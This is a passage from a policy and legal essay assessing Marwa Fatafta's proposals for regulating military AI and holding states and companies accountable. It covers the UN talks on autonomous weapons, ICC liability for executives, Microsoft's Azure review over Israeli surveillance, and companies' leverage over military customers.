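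One of those caveats is a national-security exemption. Vogiatzoglou finds it especially hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the organisation's founding achievement, has no such exclusion. The treaty includes a reminder of its parties' other international obligations, which is meant to compensate for the exemption. Its explanatory report mentions the European Convention and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Vogiatzoglou writes that both remain binding on EU members when they use AI. Israel is not a party to the European Convention, so the Convention can't be used to hold it accountable.

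Israel's signature is therefore good evidence for Fatafta's complaint about the treaty, since a government could sign it without changing how it chose targets. It is not evidence that Israel broke the treaty. Fatafta is criticizing the governments that negotiated a human rights treaty on AI but exempted the most dangerous uses.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States discuss military AI at the UN in two processes. The older one concerns autonomous weapons and takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

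In 2023, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft, the "rolling text", between sessions. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

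The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. He and the Red Cross renewed their joint appeal for bans and restrictions in August but did not ask for a blanket ban, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November.

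The UN conference ended on 21 November without committing to binding rules, agreeing only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told the Inter Press Service that Russia insisted on dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions", and that the verb became "elaborate" rather than "negotiate". He said Russia had also blocked the opening session in a dispute over the EU's right to speak, so the conference never formally adopted an agenda (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement".

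Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UK, France and Germany also resisted binding rules, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of a Guardian report. If that is right, France and Germany were reluctant to write new international law on autonomous weapons, even though they were among the governments that kept warfare out of the EU's AI Act on the grounds that international law suited it better.

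The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, votes on autonomous weapons every autumn. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved the first resolution in 2023 with 164 states in favour. The number fell to 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, when five states voted against and eight abstained. It rose to 163 by October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Fewer states support a treaty than these votes suggest. The 2025 resolution only called on the CCW to finish its draft elements with a view to future negotiations, and fewer than half as many states have endorsed the rolling text as a basis for those negotiations.

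States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did in the Oslo Process that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Rauf thinks whether they will depends on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the pro-treaty majority has the political will to leave. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and Russia and the United States very probably would not join.

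### The UN talks on AI in the military domain

The newer UN process covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems, so it could apply to Lavender, unlike a treaty on autonomous weapons. It began in 2024 with General Assembly resolution 79/239, which led to a report by the Secretary-General in June 2025. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which the Netherlands and South Korea had introduced and which set up three days of informal talks in Geneva. The First Committee had approved it by 166 votes to five, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That was ten more votes than the resolution on autonomous weapons received on the same day, perhaps because it called only for talks.

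The talks took place on 15–17 June 2026, and the coalition published its joint statement on the first day. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that many governments and campaigners argued, much as Fatafta and the coalition did, that AI speeds up decisions, leaves less time for informed human judgement and could undermine compliance with IHL. They considered options ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill.

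A binding ban would give Fatafta most of what she wants from states. Governments have discussed one at the UN, which is some progress, but they reached no consensus, and Russia's representative adamantly opposed any binding measure. The United States, which had used Maven to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year, did not attend. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that states use the following months to work out what the General Assembly should consider in the autumn. The Assembly's resolutions cannot by themselves oblige an army to stop using AI to choose targets.

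## Who should answer for harm done with military AI?

New treaties would mostly govern future wars. Fatafta also wants somebody to answer for what has already happened in Gaza, and for that she relies largely on existing export law, criminal courts and the UN Guiding Principles.

### What she asks of states

The coalition wants states to disclose how they use AI in hostilities. On Computer Says Maybe, Fatafta proposed labels and export controls for technology that companies sell for military use. She thinks sellers benefit from a "manufactured fog" between civilian and military products. Her example was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry. She said that in the contract's early years, company spokespeople repeatedly told reporters the work was not for sensitive military use.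 A compulsory label would have required the companies to tell a regulator what the ministry was buying.

Little law supports the demand for disclosure. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) point out in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that Israel never ratified it, and they find no customary rule requiring Israel to carry out such reviews. The United States has not ratified the protocol either, and a state that conducts a review can keep it secret. So the coalition is asking for a political decision, though a fairly modest one. An army could publish how often its software is wrong and how long its officers spend checking each target without revealing whom it plans to attack.

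Export controls have a firmer basis. Governments already license arms sales, and the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods lets them require a licence for surveillance tools that may be used in serious violations of human rights or IHL. But these rules fit cloud computing badly. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), reported evidence that the Israeli defence ministry was using the company's storage in the Netherlands. In that arrangement the customer sends its data to the server, and Microsoft need not ship any product to Israel. An effective rule would have to treat remote use of a server as an export.

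Fatafta's own doubt is political. She said governments are willing to "break their own laws" to supply their friends with even actual weapons. That is a serious problem for her proposal, which depends on the governments she distrusts. The proposal still has some value, because journalists can ask about a licensing decision and a court may be able to review it, whereas a private cloud contract may never become public.

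She also wants governments to make research and trade partnerships conditional on compliance with international law, and to sanction companies complicit in atrocities. In her brief for Al-Shabaka, she supports this with figures on Israel's high-tech industry, which gets about 91% of its funding from the private sector and roughly 80% of its venture capital from abroad. She concludes that foreign investors, universities and companies are "directly implicated" in financing military technology. But the figures cover the whole industry, including firms that sell nothing to an army, so they show how much pressure foreign investors could apply rather than how many are complicit.

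### The 2024 advisory opinion

In July 2024, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and that other states must not help to maintain it. Fatafta argues that the opinion makes lawsuits possible against governments with economic or military ties to Israel, and against companies based in those countries whose technology materially supports the occupation. On the basis of the same opinion, *Artificial Intelligence, Cultural Rights, and the Right to Development*, by the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq, calls on states to prohibit the export, licensing or provision of AI, cloud and surveillance technology that enables Israel to target Palestinian civilians.

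The opinion supports only part of this. It is not itself binding, although the judges were describing duties they considered already binding. They addressed states and the UN, so anyone suing a company would need a national law to sue under. They also expressly left out Israel's conduct in Gaza in response to the attack of 7 October 2023, and most of the reported AI targeting took place during that response. The opinion is therefore much better authority against face recognition at West Bank checkpoints than against Lavender. For Gaza, Fatafta would do better to rely on states' duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions or their duty to prevent genocide.

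### Who can stand trial

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try commanders and executives but not companies, because its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, gives it jurisdiction only over "natural persons", meaning human beings. France proposed including companies when states negotiated the treaty in 1998. The proposal failed, partly because many countries did not hold companies criminally liable under their own law.

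The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Palestine is a member, so the court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed there by people of any nationality, which could in principle include an American executive. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, so the court cannot claim jurisdiction over the Minab school strike unless Iran accepts its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council refers the case.

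An executive would most likely be charged with aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a crime. The Rome Statute requires that the person assisted the crime, for instance by providing the means, and did so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The purpose requirement is the main obstacle, because a manager who sold cloud storage to an army, knowing that the army might misuse it, can say that the purpose was to make money. The same manager might have been guilty under the rules of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which required only that the help had a substantial effect and that the helper knew about the crime. Lawyers disagree about how strictly the ICC should read "purpose".

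Another provision of the Rome Statute may suit these cases better. It covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. The ICC used it in 2014 to convict Germain Katanga as an accessory. Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, had supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro.

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to extend that reasoning to AI. They ask who is criminally responsible when software leads people to attack the wrong target. The analyst who approved the strike may honestly have believed the target was a militant, and guilt could then depend on whether trusting the software was reasonable. The programmers and the people who bought the system were far from the strike. Scharf and Bazzy would treat the software as a "digital subordinate", so that commanders answer for it as they do for soldiers whose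 crimes they should have known about and prevented. They would also treat it as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that developers, buyers and operators who knowingly contributed could be accessories.

Their aim is sensible, because punishing only the analyst would spare whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough. But both analogies have problems. A commander answers for crimes that subordinates commit, but software can't commit a crime because, as Scharf and Bazzy accept, it has no intent. Katanga knew that the people he helped meant to attack civilians, whereas a programmer may know only that a system makes mistakes. Scharf and Bazzy would also extend accessory liability to people who merely "should have known", a standard that the Rome Statute applies to military commanders but not to accessories. They say that none of this requires a new treaty, but it looks more like amending the statute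 than interpreting it.

Prosecutors may not need a new legal theory to charge commanders. One of the article's examples is an Israeli strike on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander whom the military correctly located with the help of AI that analysed his intercepted calls. Officers approved the attack despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. A court could ask what those officers expected and whether the deaths were excessive, just as it would if a human analyst had traced the calls. The gap in the law is much wider for engineers and for analysts who made honest mistakes.

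Fatafta acknowledges that a technology executive's trial may seem remote and that evidence, intent and jurisdiction would all be difficult. She still considers it worth pursuing, and cites the ICC prosecutor's draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes as an overdue recognition that atrocities have a digital side. The policy could make investigators more likely to look for server records and support contracts, which would help with the evidence but not with proving purpose. It can't create crimes or extend the court's jurisdiction. Political pressure is another obstacle, as when the United States sanctioned Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, after she published a report on corporate complicity.

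### What companies are supposed to do

The UN Guiding Principles distinguish companies by how they are involved in a harm:

- A company that causes harm should stop and help to put it right.
- A company that contributes to harm should stop contributing, use its leverage over others to reduce whatever harm remains, and help to put it right.
- A company that is only linked to harm, through a customer's use of its product, should use its leverage to try to end the harm. If it has none and cannot gain any, it should consider ending the relationship. It is not expected to provide a remedy.

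Fatafta writes that companies in conflict zones must treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance. The Guiding Principles recommend this for companies everywhere, but no one enforces the principles directly, and the recommendation becomes a legal duty only where a statute or court makes it one.

Companies can drop their own promises just as easily. In her October 2025 brief, Fatafta says that Google and OpenAI both abandoned their commitments against military AI "earlier this year". She is right about Google, which changed its AI principles in February 2025, but OpenAI had removed its ban on military use in January 2024. Al-Haq gets Google's date wrong, placing both changes before March 2024.

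### Microsoft

Microsoft is the best-documented case. According to leaked figures in Fatafta's brief, the Israeli military's average monthly use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, rose by 60% in the first six months of the war, and its use of Azure's machine-learning tools rose 64-fold. By March 2024, the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology was nearly 200 times its level just before the war. The defence ministry also bought about 19,000 hours of engineering and consultancy for around $10 million.

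These numbers don't show what the military was doing. A 200-fold increase may start from almost nothing, and Al-Haq, citing the Associated Press, says the military made heavy use of transcription and translation tools. The numbers are better evidence that Microsoft should have asked questions, because a supplier whose AI sales to an army jump this much during a war has good reason to find out why.

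In May 2025, Microsoft acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). After an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used "to target or harm people" in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It also said it had given limited emergency help after 7 October to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. It admitted that it could not see how its technology was used on the ministry's own servers, or what the ministry did on the government cloud that other companies supplied.

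On 6 August, the Guardian revealed the archive of intercepted Palestinian calls on Azure. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report and had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. The investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own business records, because the company refuses to read customers' content. This policy protects customers' privacy, but it made it harder to find out whether a customer was violating other people's privacy. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

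Fatafta claims more than the documents support. She writes that the review confirmed prohibited surveillance and that Microsoft admitted its technology was complicit. Smith never said outright the ministry had broken the rules, although it is hard to see why else the company would have cut it off. Fatafta also describes the May statement as a denial about mass surveillance, but it was mainly about targeting and harm. The September findings seriously undermined Microsoft's assurance that the ministry had kept to its terms, but they did not establish whether the military had used Azure to choose targets.

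Nor did the final account, which appeared on 4 June 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). In Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company says the factual findings have not changed and promises five improvements:

- stricter human rights reviews before it signs national security contracts;
- a closer look at how it manages employees' foreign security clearances;
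- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use;
- more guidance for employees on those policies;
- more ways for employees to raise concerns, including anonymously.

Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation. The Decoder (2026) noted that the summary omits the departure of the head of Microsoft Israel, whom local media had linked to ethics violations. HG (2026) reported in *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation* that the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid called the investigation a sham.

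Microsoft does not say whether it contributed to harm or was only linked to it. That depends largely on how much its services helped and on what it knew or should have known. It seems only linked to harm where it supplied ordinary office software, but the view that it contributed is more persuasive where it stored and processed an archive of intercepted calls, especially if its engineers helped to set the system up. If it did contribute, Microsoft owed more than better procedures, and none of the five improvements offers anything to the people whose calls the military recorded.

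### Do companies lose their leverage once they sign?

Fatafta says that companies have no leverage over governments once they enter military contracts. Microsoft is a counterexample, since it switched off services to a ministry that was still its customer. But it could only end its own part in the surveillance. Microsoft said press reports suggested that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. The news agency JNS later reported that the ministry was expected to seek renewal of key Microsoft contracts, probably on a smaller scale.

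Google and Amazon may have signed away the rules that Microsoft relied on. The coalition cites reports that they suspended their terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government. Fatafta also says that Amazon reportedly gave direct help in verifying targets for airstrikes. Her brief doesn't make clear whether Amazon's staff did this or the army did it with data on Amazon's servers, and the difference matters a great deal. The US digital rights group EFF wrote to both companies about their human rights promises and got no substantive answer.

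Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder case, because the customer was the company's own government. Anthropic said it had resisted allowing its services to be used for surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government then declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, US Central Command apparently used Claude against Iran anyway, and by 6 March 2026 Anthropic was seeking a compromise.

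So Anthropic could still refuse, but refusing was expensive and did not keep Claude out of the war. Its two conditions would not have kept Claude out either, since neither ruled out using it to help people choose targets abroad. OpenAI amended its own Pentagon contract to say that its systems "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. That shows a supplier can improve its terms after signing, though the change did not protect Palestinians or Iranians.

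The coalition wrote in a statement published by Access Now that companies "may have limited agency" once they have signed, which fits these cases better than Fatafta's claim that they have none. A company has the most leverage when it runs the service on its own servers, has kept its terms of service and has a foreign customer that cannot easily punish it. It has the least when its own government is the buyer and a rival is ready to take over. This is a good reason to settle the limits before signing and, as Fatafta insists, to apply the rules to every supplier.

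### Workers, warnings and complaints

Some of the pressure on these companies has come from their own staff. On 27 April 2026, more than 560 Google employees signed a letter urging the company not to let the US government use its AI in classified military operations. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, resigned over Google's Pentagon deal. Employees who protest can lose their jobs. Microsoft dismissed five people in connection with protests over its Israeli contracts, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*.

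Fatafta wants lawyers to work more closely with employees who can expose secret contracts and help gather evidence. Mahmoudi told Computer Says Maybe that a written warning to executives could one day show a court that they knew about the risks and did nothing. Such knowledge matters both for a group crime under the Rome Statute and for deciding whether a company contributed to harm. A warning would be less useful for proving that an executive's purpose was to facilitate a crime.

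Legal groups are already sending Microsoft such warnings, which are not lawsuits and do not oblige it to act. On 7 December 2026, a coalition sent the company and its executives a second one, arguing that Microsoft's products were probably contributing substantially to Israeli violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

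A complaint announced the same day may be a more practical route. The Rights Forum, a Dutch advocacy group, and the corporate watchdog Eko asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups rely on a whistleblower's records, which Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed. The app is a tool of the occupation, not a targeting system, so the 2024 advisory opinion is more relevant here than to the war in Gaza. The regulator also has powers over data processing in the Netherlands, and the groups shouldn't need to prove that anyone committed a war crime.
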